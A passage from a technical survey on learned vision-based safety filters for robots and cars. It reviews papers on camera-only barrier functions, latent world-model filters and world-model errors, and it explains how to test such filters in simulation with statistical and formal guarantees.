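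These methods are hard to use on a road mainly because they assume a static scene. By the time the program has reconstructed a moving van, the van is somewhere else. Even with a perfect map of the current moment, the filter would also need the van's speed and direction.

### A camera-only copy of a privileged filter

*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) moves the position estimates and the barrier calculation into training. The paper studies a small wheeled robot, not a road car, in places such as a lobby and a library. In a simulator built from camera recordings of each place, a privileged filter corrects the policy's commands using the positions of the robot, the obstacles and a walking person. A student network learns to produce the same corrected commands from three recent images, the robot's speed and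 the policy's command.

To avoid labels the student couldn't predict, the researchers had the teacher account for the person only if the person appeared in one of the three images. The teacher estimates where the person has gone since then and adds a margin in case they have sped up or turned. It also labels many altered commands for each saved moment, so the student is trained on both commands that need correcting and commands that don't. The altered commands increased the training data for each place from about 1.5 million examples to 12 million.

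They tested three driving policies in three places, with 100 simulated trials for each combination of policy, place and filter. The averages over all nine combinations of policy and place were:

| Filter | Reached the goal | No collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| NeRF-CBF | 37.0% | 66.4% |
| SAFER-Splat | 63.0% | 72.7% |
| Camera-only student | 74.0% | 86.1% |
| Privileged teacher | 76.8% | 91.5% |

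The student performed nearly as well as its teacher and better than both older methods, even though the older methods received the person's true position. But the older methods did not account for the person's speed, and the researchers had to adapt them to a task with moving people, which neither was designed for. NeRF-CBF also often stopped the robot when none of its sampled commands passed, so the robot reached the goal less often than it did with no filter.

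Removing the teacher's extra margin raised the student's collisions with the person from 10.8% to 15.3% of trials. It also reduced timeouts from 12.1% to 9.2%, so the margin made the robot safer around people but slower to finish.

The real robot avoided collisions in 79% of trials with the filter and 43% without it, across 180 trials split evenly between the two. The five people who walked in front of the robot had not appeared in the training data, and each decision took 9.2 milliseconds on the robot's own computer. This is fairly strong evidence that the copied filter still helps outside the simulator, but the filter does not guarantee safety, and the robot still collided in about one in five trials with it.

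A road car would be a much harder case. The researchers trained a separate student for each place and have not yet shown that a student works in a new one. In one demonstration, the robot's target speed was 0.75 m/s. At that speed, gentle braking at 1 m/s² stops it in less than 30 centimetres. The car in the braking example needs 18.75 metres, so its filter would have to detect danger from much farther away, where another vehicle covers only a small part of the image.

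## Filters that judge danger directly from images or learned features

The filters in the previous section first turn an image into positions and distances. A network can skip that step and learn from experience how dangerous a view is. Designers then don't have to choose which quantities to estimate, but they can't check the network's internal numbers, because those numbers have no agreed meaning.

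### SAGE: a safety value from the camera view

Chen and colleagues built SAGE, their camera-based racing system, for the simulated 3.8-kilometre Thruxton circuit in Learn-to-Race. An encoder trained to reproduce camera images and road boundaries compresses each image into 32 numbers. A second network uses these numbers, the speed and a proposed command u to estimate the safety value Q(x, u), with the distance to the road edge as the margin.

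After each step, the training program moves the estimate towards a target:

- Q(x, u) ← (1 − β) · l(x) + β · min{l(x), Q(x′, u′)}

Here x is the compressed image and the speed, l(x) is the present distance to the edge, x′ is what the car observes one step later, and u′ is the fallback policy's command at that point. This is the discounted safety Bellman equation, except that it uses the fallback's command instead of the best one, because steering and acceleration vary continuously and the program can't try every command. While the fallback is still learning, its command is often worse than the best one, which makes the estimates more conservative. The discount factor β rises from 0.85 to 1 during training, which reduces the optimism that discounting causes.

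The distance l(x) is needed only for training. On the track, the switching rule uses Q alone:

- if Q(x, u) ≥ 3 metres, the car carries out the policy's command
- otherwise it carries out the fallback's command

The three metres are roughly the length of the car.

Chen and colleagues compared SAGE with two versions of the same driving policy, one with no filter and one with a fixed filter. The fixed filter had an advantage because it read the car's true position and heading. It used safety values computed in advance from a kinematic bicycle model, which ignores tyre slip. The researchers trained each policy from scratch five times, with a different random seed each time.

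At first, the unfiltered car completed slightly more than 5% of a lap, while the car with the fixed filter completed close to 80%. But the fixed filter braked hard whenever the car was less than safe, so the car drove at under 10 km/h. As the policy learned to avoid triggering the filter, it drove faster. The filter's full braking and steering towards the centre line then made the tyres lose grip, so the car spun and completed less of the lap.

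By the end of training, the car completed 79.9% of a lap on average with SAGE, 61.6% with no filter and 49.1% with the fixed filter. The fixed filter was given the car's exact position, but this didn't make up for its incorrect model of the physics. Its safety margin was 4.2 metres, and with SAGE's 3-metre margin the average fell to 25.7%.

Results varied between seeds by 23 percentage points for SAGE and about 40 for the other two, so five runs are too few to rank the methods firmly. SAGE also trained and drove on the same circuit, Thruxton, so it may have learned that track's edges rather than road edges in general. A car that leaves a fifth of the lap unfinished on average is far from safe, and human drivers completed every lap in this benchmark.

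### Three ways to learn without a vehicle model

SAGE learned by driving off the track many times. Yang and Sibai describe three methods that can learn from recorded drives, although one also uses a simulator. None needs equations for how the car moves.

An in-distribution barrier function is learned from recordings of expert driving. The training method labels every recorded state as safe and unfamiliar states as unsafe. It produces the unfamiliar states by picking commands that the expert would be unlikely to give and predicting where they lead. One network learns how the state changes with each command, and another learns a barrier function B that is positive on the safe states, is negative on the unsafe ones and satisfies the barrier condition for the recorded commands. An unfamiliar state isn't always dangerous, so the filter may block a sensible manoeuvre that the expert never needed.

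SABLAS also learns a motion model and a barrier, but it corrects the model with a simulator. Suppose the learned model predicts that the vehicle will be 18.6 metres from an obstacle at the next step, and the simulator gives 18.4. SABLAS trains the barrier on the simulator's 18.4 metres and uses the learned model only to estimate how a slightly different command would have changed that distance. It then drives with the resulting controller, collects new examples and repeats.

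The discriminating-hyperplane method doesn't predict motion at all. A network takes the state and returns a vector a and a number b, and the filter allows any command u that satisfies

- a(x) · u ≥ b(x)

In the earlier braking example, where the smooth filter required at least 5.5 m/s² of braking at 20 metres, u is the acceleration, a is −1 and b is 5.5. The network would learn a and b from examples of safe and unsafe commands. When a command combines steering and acceleration, the condition's boundary is a straight line that separates the safe commands from the unsafe ones.

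### The DeepAccident tests

Yang and Sibai trained all three kinds of filter on DeepAccident's simulated junction crashes. They passed the images from six cameras through a vision network that other researchers had trained on large image collections, and kept its weights fixed. The filter therefore didn't have to learn to interpret images using only a few crash recordings. A small network then combined the six results with the previous state and command.

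With VC-1, a vision network pretrained partly on robotics data, the filters classified recorded commands as follows:

| Method | Safe commands classified correctly | Unsafe commands classified correctly | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution barrier | 92.4% | 44.5% | 83.0 |
| SABLAS | 86.7% | 53.6% | 69.7 |
| Hyperplane | 26.8% | 91.8% | 69.5 |

The AUC is the chance, in percent, that a filter rates a random safe command above a random unsafe one, so guessing gives 50. At these settings, the in-distribution barrier missed more than half of the unsafe commands, and the hyperplane filter would have blocked almost three quarters of the safe ones. The barrier's higher AUC suggests that a stricter threshold would give it a better balance between missing unsafe commands and blocking safe ones.

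Filters that received the true positions and speeds of all vehicles had lower AUCs, 76.9 for the in-distribution barrier and 67.7 for SABLAS. Yang and Sibai suggest that images contain useful details beyond position and speed, such as which way a vehicle is facing. But exact positions and speeds should be enough to predict most collisions, so the low scores may also mean that these methods use them poorly.

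Yang and Sibai labelled commands unsafe only from half a second before the collision. At 50 km/h the car covers 6.9 metres in that time, but it needs almost 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². A command given at that speed 10 metres before an obstacle is therefore labelled safe, even though the car can no longer stop in time. They acknowledge that some of these labels may be wrong.

The recordings also contain only one command for each moment, so the filters had no examples of what a different command would have done. In the in-distribution and SABLAS filters, the barrier condition ended up depending almost entirely on the state rather than the command. Such a filter may raise an alarm, but its output doesn't indicate whether braking or steering would help.

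The test was also offline, because the researchers had no code to rerun the crashes. The filters classified recorded moments and never changed what a car did, so a high score would not have shown that any filter could prevent a crash.

In *Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters*, Tabbara and Sibai (2024) tried to improve the scores by combining filters. They trained five versions for each pairing of the three methods with two vision networks, VC-1 and CLIP. A majority vote of all 30 correctly classified 77.0% of safe commands and 81.0% of unsafe ones, a better balance than any of the methods achieved alone. A single SABLAS filter with VC-1, made about eight times larger, correctly classified 82.3% of safe commands but only 57.5% of unsafe ones, so the benefit seems to come from variety rather than size. Voting also helped on towns left out of training, though usually by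 less.

These figures are still too low for a car. If one command in 1,000 were unsafe, then out of 10,000 commands the ensemble would catch about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and block about 2,300 safe ones, so only one intervention in about 285 would be justified. Voting also doesn't give the filter a simple limit on commands, so finding the closest command that most members accept is much harder than solving a quadratic program. Tabbara and Sibai consider this calculation unsuitable for real-time use and suggest a shortcut that uses only the filters that voted against the original command.

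### Latent safety filters

A filter needs to know what would have happened after other commands, and a world model can supply an estimate. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced latent safety filters, which learn in four steps:

1. A world model learns from recorded images and commands. Its encoder turns each image into a latent state z, and a second network predicts the next latent state from z and a command.
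2. People or a simulator label each image as failed or not failed. A classifier learns a margin l(z) from these labels, positive for safe latent states and negative for failed ones.
3. Reinforcement learning estimates V(z) using the world model in place of the real world. The program encodes a recorded image, tries commands, follows the predicted latent states for a limited number of steps and applies the discounted safety Bellman equation.
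4. When the robot operates, the filter encodes the current image and predicts where the nominal policy's command will lead. If V of the predicted state is above a threshold, the command goes through. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

The labels mark only images in which the failure has already happened. Learning V extends the warning back to when the failure became unavoidable. In one simulated robot-arm test, V turned negative at step 14, as two blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen over. The method therefore works for failures that are easy to recognise but hard to express as a distance, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

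The first test used a simple simulated car, shown from above, that moved at 1 m/s and had to avoid one round obstacle. This problem is small enough for a grid method to solve exactly. The image-based fallback avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 positions where doing so was possible but difficult. A learned fallback that received the true state succeeded from 244. The other tests used robot arms. A real arm picking up an open bag of sweets spilled some in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it.

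In the toy-car test, the researchers also trained a world model on recordings that contained no right turns. The filter then classified positions as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. That mistake made the filter more cautious, but a gap in the data can also make it miss a danger. According to the paper, a filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the recordings have to include some failures.

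### Smoother corrections

The original latent filter switches abruptly to its fallback, which can prevent the robot from finishing its task. The smooth filters described earlier would interfere less, but they need a V that falls gradually as the robot gets closer to danger.

In the braking example, where the car needs 18.75 metres to stop, V falls steadily as the car approaches if l is the distance to the obstacle. If l is instead a classifier's output, 1 before contact and −1 afterwards, V is 1 at 19 metres and −1 at 18.5. At 19 metres, V then gives a smooth filter no indication that holding speed is worse than braking gently, unless the filter's next prediction already crosses the boundary.

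*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, limiting the steepness of l also limits the steepness of V. During training, the paper's method, LatentCBF, therefore penalises sharp changes in the classifier's output. It still needs only failed and not-failed labels. The resulting margin changes gradually enough for the filter to compare commands, though it isn't a real distance.

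LatentCBF also addresses a problem with the training examples. In reinforcement learning, these usually contain commands from the fallback policy, so Q is most accurate for very cautious behaviour. But a smooth filter has to judge the nominal policy's commands, which the fallback policy might never try. LatentCBF therefore trains on commands from both policies. Its interventions were 45% smoother in simulation, and on a real robot arm it raised the rate of safely completed tasks to 80%, from 38% with the switching filter.

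### Frozen or fine-tuned vision networks

In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a filter should keep its vision network frozen or continue training it on the safety task (fine-tuning). They ran the filters on a toy car with two obstacles, a small simulated car that had to reach a goal past hazards, and a simulated humanoid robot that placed an apple in a bowl.

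Fine-tuning reduced the number of safety violations in 16 of 18 comparisons, but sometimes the car also reached its goal much less often. In the hazard course, the unfiltered car always reached its goal, with an average of 61 violations per run. A filter with frozen VC-1 features reduced this to 53 violations, and the car reached the goal in 38% of runs. With fine-tuning, there were 19 violations, but the car reached the goal in only 24% of runs. Comparing violations alone would therefore favor a filter that usually keeps the car from reaching its goal.

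Fine-tuning also changes the latent states, so a world model trained on the old ones no longer fits. The researchers dropped its predictions and judged each command directly with Q, as SAGE does. In the two harder tasks, this usually worked better than a frozen network with a world model. In a driving simulator, a world model can be useful as a memory, because a single image doesn't show how fast another vehicle is moving. It may not be needed to predict what follows from a command, since the simulator can already show that.

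The study used CARLA only to test failure classifiers on a car following another vehicle, not to run a filter. In that test, fine-tuning raised the correlation between the classifier's output and actual failures from 0.24 to 0.60 with one version of the DINOv2 vision network, but lowered it from 0.56 to 0.43 with VC-1. In the other tasks, a good failure classifier often didn't lead to a good filter, because recognising a crash is easier than recognising that one has become unavoidable.

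### Safe and unsafe situations with the same latent state

A latent filter can use only the information that its encoder keeps. World models are usually trained to predict the next latent state, and a model can do this well even if its encoder discards information that matters for safety. If a street with a cyclist and the same street without one produce the same latent state, the filter treats them the same way, so it will either miss the danger or block a safe command.

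*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested filters on a simulated ball in a maze. A randomly placed block appeared in the camera images but not in the ball's position and speed data. The filter checked each planned push and braked the ball if it rejected one. The researchers used held-out examples to set each filter's threshold so that about 2% of unsafe pushes would get through, then compared how many safe pushes each filter rejected.

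One study compared three designs for a learned safety filter. The first applies a classifier to the latent state of a world model trained without safety labels. The second also uses the safety labels to train the world model. The third leaves the world model unchanged and gives the filter its own encoder, trained only on the safety labels.

| Encoder | Safe pushes rejected | Unsafe pushes towards the block accepted | Goals reached |
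|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of its goals, but it hit a wall in 37% of runs and the block in 11%. The filter with its own encoder reduced these collisions to 6% and 1%.

A more direct test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, rejecting the push in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116. The block was clearly visible in the images, but that model's encoder had discarded it. With the separate encoder, the filter was right about both scenes in 86% of pairs.

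The table also shows that an overall error rate can hide a specific weakness. The filter on the ordinary world model met its 2% target across all unsafe pushes because most were towards walls, and it could detect those from the ball's position. But it accepted more than 15% of the dangerous pushes towards the block. A driving filter could similarly meet its target by handling common dangers well while missing most cyclists.

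Mootz and colleagues also define an overlap score. They divide the latent states and pushes into groups of similar cases and calculate the share of safe cases whose group also contains an unsafe one. The overlap was 96% to 97% for the ordinary world model and 44% to 46% for the separate encoder. The score overstates the problem because a single unsafe case makes every safe case in its group count as overlapping. A trained classifier can make finer distinctions, which is why the filter rejected 30% of safe pushes rather than 96%.

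The separate encoder is a convincing solution in this maze, but the study covers only one task and one world model. The 2% target applies to random pushes like those in the data, but a planner may propose different ones. An encoder also can't recover information that isn't in the image.

### When the world model predicts wrongly

A filter may also describe the present accurately and still predict the wrong future. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a toy car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The world model kept predicting the old speed, so the safety value V stayed too high and the original latent filter intervened too late to prevent a collision.

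Two newer filters, UNISafe and ACoFi, were supposed to handle such errors, but the car crashed with both. UNISafe makes predictions with several networks and treats a state as unsafe when the predictions differ. In the slippery area, the networks all made similar, wrong predictions. ACoFi adjusts its threshold when the learned safety value is inconsistent with the target used to train it. The value and the target both come from the same faulty world model, so they can be consistent even when neither matches what the car is doing.

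Cao and Bansal instead measure the prediction error, which is the distance between the latent state the world model predicts and the one the encoder computes from the next image. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius around its next prediction and takes the lowest V it finds within that radius. Suppose the threshold is 0.15, and V is 0.3 at the predicted state but 0.1 at the worst state nearby. The original filter would accept the command, but the new one would reject it. When predictions are accurate, the radius shrinks and the filter interferes less.

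On the slippery surface, the prediction error rose as soon as the car sped up, and the filter steered it away in time. The larger tests used robot arms. In one, a real arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and the researchers replayed recorded attempts with each filter on. When the world model received delayed images, the new filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best older one. UNISafe did well when the arm jerked, because its networks classed the movement as unfamiliar. But in a simulated arm task, it raised so many alarms that the robot often stalled.

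The new filter can react only after a prediction has gone wrong, as Cao and Bansal acknowledge. On an icy road, the first large error may come when the car is already sliding. The error check also relies on the encoder. If the encoder discards a cyclist, the cyclist is missing from both the predicted and the actual latent state, and the error can stay small. A filter may need both the error check, which addresses wrong predictions, and a separate safety encoder, which would address this weakness.

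### Predicting collision risk in traffic

None of these experiments let a latent filter control a car in road traffic, even in simulation. The closest related work is *SAFER*, a driving planner unrelated to the SAFER-Splat drone filter. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it in CARLA and MetaDrive. It uses a latent world model, but its input is a privileged view from above rather than camera images.

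SAFER evaluates many possible command sequences. For each one, the world model predicts a series of latent states and the probability that the car will have collided by each future step. The planner subtracts a penalty for this risk from the expected driving reward and carries out the first command of the best sequence.

To collect examples of bad driving, Qu and colleagues had half-trained policies drive in simulation, deliberately disturbed the car's commands and did not intervene when it made mistakes. An expert policy labelled every state, as in DAgger. They report that the trained network predicted collisions in recorded drives before they happened, without false alarms. With the full system, the car completed 95% of its CARLA routes on average, the highest figure in their comparison.

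Errors in a world model affect a planner more than a filter that checks one command at a time, because the planner searches for the sequence of commands with the best predicted result and so tends to pick sequences that the model rates too highly. SAFER therefore continues to train on its own driving. Every type of collision was rarer when SAFER updated its reward and risk predictions along with its motion predictions than when it updated the motion predictions alone.

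SAFER's risk estimate isn't a safety filter, because nothing separate from the planner can reject a command. The penalty for risk is also capped, so a large enough expected reward can outweigh a likely collision. A filter could instead use the estimate to reject any command whose predicted risk is above a fixed threshold.

Such a filter would also inherit the assumption that braking harder does not increase the risk, because SAFER's training discourages the network from predicting otherwise. This is sensible on a straight, dry road with nobody close behind, but in a fast bend, hard braking can make the car spin, as it did with the fixed filter at Thruxton.

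## How to test a safety filter in a simulator

A crash-free drive with a safety filter on is weak evidence that the filter works, because the policy might have driven just as safely without it. To find out what the filter contributes, testers run the same scenarios repeatedly, changing one thing at a time.

### Four filters and four kinds of driver

Every scenario runs four times, from the same starting state and with the same traffic.

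| Run | What it shows |
|---|---|
| No filter | How often the policy fails by itself |
| Simple braking rule | How many of those failures a few lines of code would prevent |
| Learned filter with camera images | What learning adds to the simple rule |
| Learned filter with the true state | How many of the remaining failures come from reading the images |

The rule could be "brake fully when the stopping distance is longer than the gap". It should estimate the gap from the same images that the learned filter receives. If the rule uses the true state from the simulator instead, it may do well only because it has better information than the filter.

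In VISTA, the crash rate of a barrier filter fell from 28% to about 3% when the filter received the obstacle's true state. For a filter that works on a latent state, a large gap between runs with and without the true state suggests that the latent state leaves out something that matters for safety, contrary to the central assumption described in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025).

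However, a filter that receives the true state isn't necessarily the best possible filter. In maze tests by Mootz and colleagues, a small classifier set to miss about 2% of dangerous pushes rejected 25.9% of safe pushes when it received exact positions and speeds, but only 16.1% when it used the output of an encoder trained on safety labels. Even with exact coordinates, the classifier still has to learn which combinations lead to a collision. If the true-state version does worse, the problem is probably in its training.

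Testers then repeat all four runs with different nominal policies:

- A good policy rarely needs help, so nearly every intervention is unnecessary. It shows how much the filter gets in the way.
- A poor policy, such as one saved early in training, makes plausible mistakes often. It shows how many the filter can correct.
- Random commands take the car into states that no trained policy visits, and can expose gaps in the filter's training. At Thruxton, even a crude filter took a barely trained policy from about 5% of a lap to almost 80%.
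- Human drivers react to the filter and may come to rely on it. Nobody can send a person back to the same bend with no memory of it, so testers need separate groups, as in the Assetto Corsa study.

A fifth option is to freeze the filter and train a new policy with it switched on. *FAITH* (2026) did this and reports safety rates of 99.98% and 100% in two simulated environments, about the same as for the policy originally trained alongside the filter. This is decent evidence that the filter hadn't just adapted to the behavior of one policy.

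### Measuring the errors

To count a filter's errors, testers need to know which commands were dangerous. They can copy the simulation at any moment, carry out the policy's command in the copy, and then let the fallback take over. If the car still fails, they label the command dangerous. Mootz and colleagues labelled their pushes this way, with braking as the fallback. The labels depend on the fallback, so a command can be labelled dangerous because braking fails, even when steering would have saved the car.

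With these labels, testers can measure five things:

- The miss rate is the share of dangerous commands that the filter lets through.
- The false intervention rate is the share of safe commands that it changes.
- The size of correction is the difference between the policy's command and the one that reaches the car, ‖u − u_nom‖.
- Conservatism is the false intervention rate at a fixed miss rate.
- Lost progress is how much less of the route the car covers, measured on scenarios that it would have finished safely without the filter.

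Conservatism should be measured at a fixed miss rate, because any filter can make fewer false interventions by missing more dangers. Mootz and colleagues fixed the rate with conformal calibration. They took one dangerous push from each of 598 held-out runs, sorted the pushes by the filter's danger score and set the threshold at the eleventh-lowest score. At that threshold, the filter would have accepted ten of the 598 pushes, just under 2%.

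The difference between two filters can depend on the miss rate at which they are tested. At a miss rate of 0.2%, the filter with its own safety encoder rejected 28% of safe pushes, while the one built on the ordinary world model rejected 67%. At 2%, the first filter rejected about half as many as the second, and at 20%, both rejected about 4%.

A low false intervention rate per command can still add up to many interventions per drive. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false intervention in T steps as

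- 1 − (1 − p)^T

where p is the rate per step. With p = 0.1% and ten decisions a second, a 20-second drive has an 18% chance of at least one. The formula treats the steps as independent. Real false alarms tend to cluster, for example whenever the car passes under a bridge, so fewer drives have one but those drives have several.

Testers should also add up the corrections over the whole drive, because a filter that makes the smallest possible correction at each moment may let the car reach a position that requires a large one. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) trained a network to estimate the corrections still to come, and the filter used that estimate when choosing each correction. Average intervention effort fell by about half over 100 collision-avoidance cases, and three separately trained networks gave similar results.

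Measuring lost progress shows whether a filter prevents collisions mainly by stopping the car. In the maze, the ball touched the walls less often with the two filters that used a world model's latent state than with the filter that had its own encoder. But those two filters left the ball stranded in 61% and 68% of the runs in which it could have reached its goal, compared with 22% for the filter with its own encoder. On Tabbara and colleagues' simulated hazard course, the car never reached its goal with one of the filters.

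### Why most interventions may be unnecessary

Suppose 1% of the moments in a drive are dangerous, and a filter intervenes in 95% of those and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 moments, it would intervene in 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 95 of its 590 interventions, about 16%, would be needed.

The false intervention rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% for half of the interventions to be needed. Raising the catch rate to 100% would increase the share of needed interventions to only about 17%.

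The same filter would look much better on a dataset with many near-crashes. In the maze recordings, 16.8% of the random pushes were dangerous. At that rate, about 79% of the filter's interventions would be justified. Testers therefore need to report how common danger was in their test, and they can't assume that a figure from random driving applies to a good policy.

### Why accuracy on recorded frames isn't enough

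A filter that recognises 95% of the dangerous frames in a recording may not react to 95% of the dangers. If each danger lasts for 20 frames and the misses are scattered, the filter usually acts within a frame or two, but if the misses cover every frame of a few encounters, it never acts in those.

A correct alarm also has to come early enough, and the fallback has to work. Recorded frames test neither.

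On Tabbara and colleagues' hazard course, for example, a failure classifier built on one version of DINOv2 tracked the simulator's own measure of danger better than one built on VC-1 (a correlation of 0.93 against 0.79). But when used in a filter, the DINOv2 network led to almost twice as many violations as the VC-1 network, and the car seldom reached its goal with either.

### How many trials are enough

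If a car crashes with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without a crash is (1 − p)^n. For p = 3% and n = 100, this is about 5%. So after 100 crash-free trials, testers can rule out crash rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. ABNet's 100 crash-free runs in VISTA are therefore compatible with an average of one crash in every 34 runs.

If n trials end without a crash, the 95% upper confidence limit on the filter's failure rate is roughly 3 / n. To show that a filter fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 trials, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a crash. If one trial ends in a crash, they need about 47,000 in total. At 20 seconds each, 30,000 trials take a week of simulated driving, or less than two hours on 100 simulators running in real time.

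The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent. If the filter's weakness is the low sun at one junction, 100 runs there with slightly different starting speeds are closer to one trial than to 100. The result also applies only to the mix of scenarios the testers drew from, so 30,000 trials without a failure on dry roads don't give a failure rate for snow.

### Sampling rare failures

Testers can run fewer trials by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road, then weighting the results to correct for this. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road on 1 in 1,000 approaches to a crossing. Testers simulate 500 approaches with a pedestrian stepping out and 500 without. The filter fails in ten of the approaches with a pedestrian and in none of the others. The estimated failure rate is 0.001 × 10 / 500, or 1 in 50,000. If testers simulated pedestrians at the real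 rate, they would need about 500,000 approaches to see ten failures.

This method is called importance sampling. The 500 approaches without a pedestrian produced no failures, but that result is still consistent with a failure rate of 0.6% in such approaches, which is 300 times the estimate. The estimate is therefore justified only if other evidence shows that these approaches are nearly always safe. It also depends on knowing how often pedestrians really step out.

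Another method, called splitting, estimates the rate of rare crashes in stages. Testers save the simulation whenever the car comes within five metres of an obstacle, restart from those states with new random events, and save again at two metres. If 1 run in 20 reaches five metres, 1 in 20 restarted from there reaches two metres, and 1 in 25 restarted from two metres ends in contact, the crash rate is the product of these fractions, or 1 in 10,000. A few hundred runs per stage give a rough estimate.

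An adversarial search also finds failures but gives no failure rate, since nobody knows how often traffic would produce the scenarios it finds.

A statistical model that takes little compute can help testers choose which starting states to test. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drives from random starting states and fitted a Gaussian process, which predicts the safety margin at untested starts and how uncertain each prediction is. They used it to find the boundary between starts that end safely and starts that don't, where a small error by the filter is most likely to change the outcome.

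### Pairs, seeds and test sets

Running the same scenarios with and without a filter also reveals crashes that the filter causes. Suppose a policy crashes in 60 of 1,000 scenarios without a filter and in 20 with one. The total falls by 40, but comparing the two runs of each scenario might show that the filter prevented 45 crashes and caused five new ones, perhaps by braking hard in front of another car. Engineers would want to study those five first.

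Comparing a run with the filter to one without it is fair only if each road user has its own stream of random numbers. If they all share one stream, the filter's braking can cause an extra random draw that changes what a pedestrian two streets away does.

Gao and colleagues paired their AlpaSim results scene by scene and calculated 95% intervals with the bootstrap, which resamples the scenes many times to measure how much the average difference varies. They also retrained their policy with different random seeds, and accepted a difference in score as real only if it exceeded 0.020 with three training seeds or 0.034 with one. The maze study accounts less well for variation between training runs, because the separate encoder was trained three times but the two designs that encoder beat were trained only once each.

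Tuning on the test scenarios makes a filter look better than it is. Suppose engineers try 20 versions, each with a true crash rate of 5%, on the same 100 scenarios. If the results vary independently, the chance that at least one version crashes no more than once is slightly better than even. The engineers would pick that version and report a rate of 1% or less, although its true rate is still 5%. Mootz and colleagues avoided this by fixing every model and setting before generating their last 1,000 runs, which included all the test data.

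### From trials to proofs

A proof can cover every starting state in a region, not just the ones that testers try. But a proof needs a mathematical description of everything in the loop, and no simple equation gives the camera image for each position of the car. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a neural network that generates images.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, developed a method called SPVT, which trains a controller so that its safety is easier to verify. For lane following in CARLA, the verification works as follows:

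1. A generator learns from 20,000 pairs of states and images. It takes the car's state and ten extra numbers, which stand for things like lighting and road texture, and produces a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels.
2. For one starting state, a verification program considers every allowed value of the extra numbers at once and calculates limits on the steering commands the controller could give.
3. A model of the car turns that range of commands into a range of possible next states.
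4. The program repeats this for K steps. If the whole range stays within 1 metre of the lane centre, it counts the start as verified.
5. It checks 2,000 random starts and converts the verified share into a guarantee for all starts from the same distribution.

With N random starts and 95% confidence, the last step is

- probability of staying in the lane ≥ verified share − √(ln 40 / 2N)

With N = 2,000, the formula subtracts about 0.03, so even a perfect result guarantees only 97%. Limiting the failure rate to 1 in 10,000 takes about 184 million verified starts with this formula, but only 30,000 with the calculation for clean trials, which uses the fact that no start failed.

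In CARLA, SPVT had higher guaranteed probabilities than three other methods of safe training, though the paper shows them only as curves. The guarantee assumes that every image the simulator's camera could produce is close to one the generator can produce. Ma and colleagues tested this by searching for the generator's closest match to each image in a test set, and the average error was small. But the proof depends on the largest error, so one badly matched image could lead to a command outside the calculated range.

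### What a generated camera can certify

Geng and colleagues remove the extra numbers from the generator, so their deterministic world model makes exactly one image from each state. Those numbers have no physical meaning, so a verifier has to allow a wide range for them, and the possible images become far more varied than any camera would produce. They train the model to reproduce the parts of the image that affect the controller most, and to make images that lead the controller to give the same command as the originals.

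The verifier divides the starting states into boxes and follows each box through the generator, the controller and the model of the car. It certifies a box as safe if every possible path from it is safe, and as unsafe if every path fails. Otherwise the box remains unknown, and the verifier splits it and tries again.

In a CARLA braking test, the car started 6 to 8 metres behind a stopped vehicle at a little over 6 m/s. It had to avoid a collision for two seconds and end no more than 3.5 metres away. After 800 seconds of computing, one splitting method left 55.55% of the starting set unknown, and the others left between 61% and 96% unknown. The remaining 44% from the first method includes starts that the verifier proved unsafe.

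The certificate covers only the substitute system, in which the generator replaces the camera. The substitute's paths differed from those with CARLA's images by an average of 4.45% of each variable's range, so a start that the verifier certified as safe by a narrow margin may be unsafe with CARLA's images. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Using a real camera adds a further difference, because the generator was trained on simulator images.

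Both projects verified a driving controller, not a safety filter. The same calculation could cover a policy and a filter together, but the policy's size is a problem. The braking controller has about 37,000 parameters, while even a small modern driving policy has tens of millions.

### Statistical guarantees for perception

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) models an object detector's success rate instead of generating images. Suppose the detector finds a car in 180 of 200 images taken from 20 to 25 metres away. The true detection rate is then probably between about 85% and 94%. The method calculates such an interval for each range of distances, widens it because the rate can change within that range, and uses the intervals to calculate the lowest probability that an automatic braking system avoids a crash. In tests with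 the YOLO11 detector in CARLA, the method did not overstate the probability of avoiding a crash, whereas simpler methods did.

A model of this kind treats each image as a new draw that depends only on the current state. If the detector misses 10% of images independently, the probability of five misses in a row is 1 in 100,000. But if it misses the same 10% of vehicles every time, perhaps because of their unusual shape, the probability is 1 in 10.

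In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) handle repeated misses by treating each environment as one example. They simulated 400 rooms containing chairs and ran a detector that draws a box around each obstacle. For each room, they calculated how much the boxes had to grow to cover every chair from all the sampled robot positions. They then chose an enlargement of 0.73 metres, which should be enough in at least 85% of new rooms.

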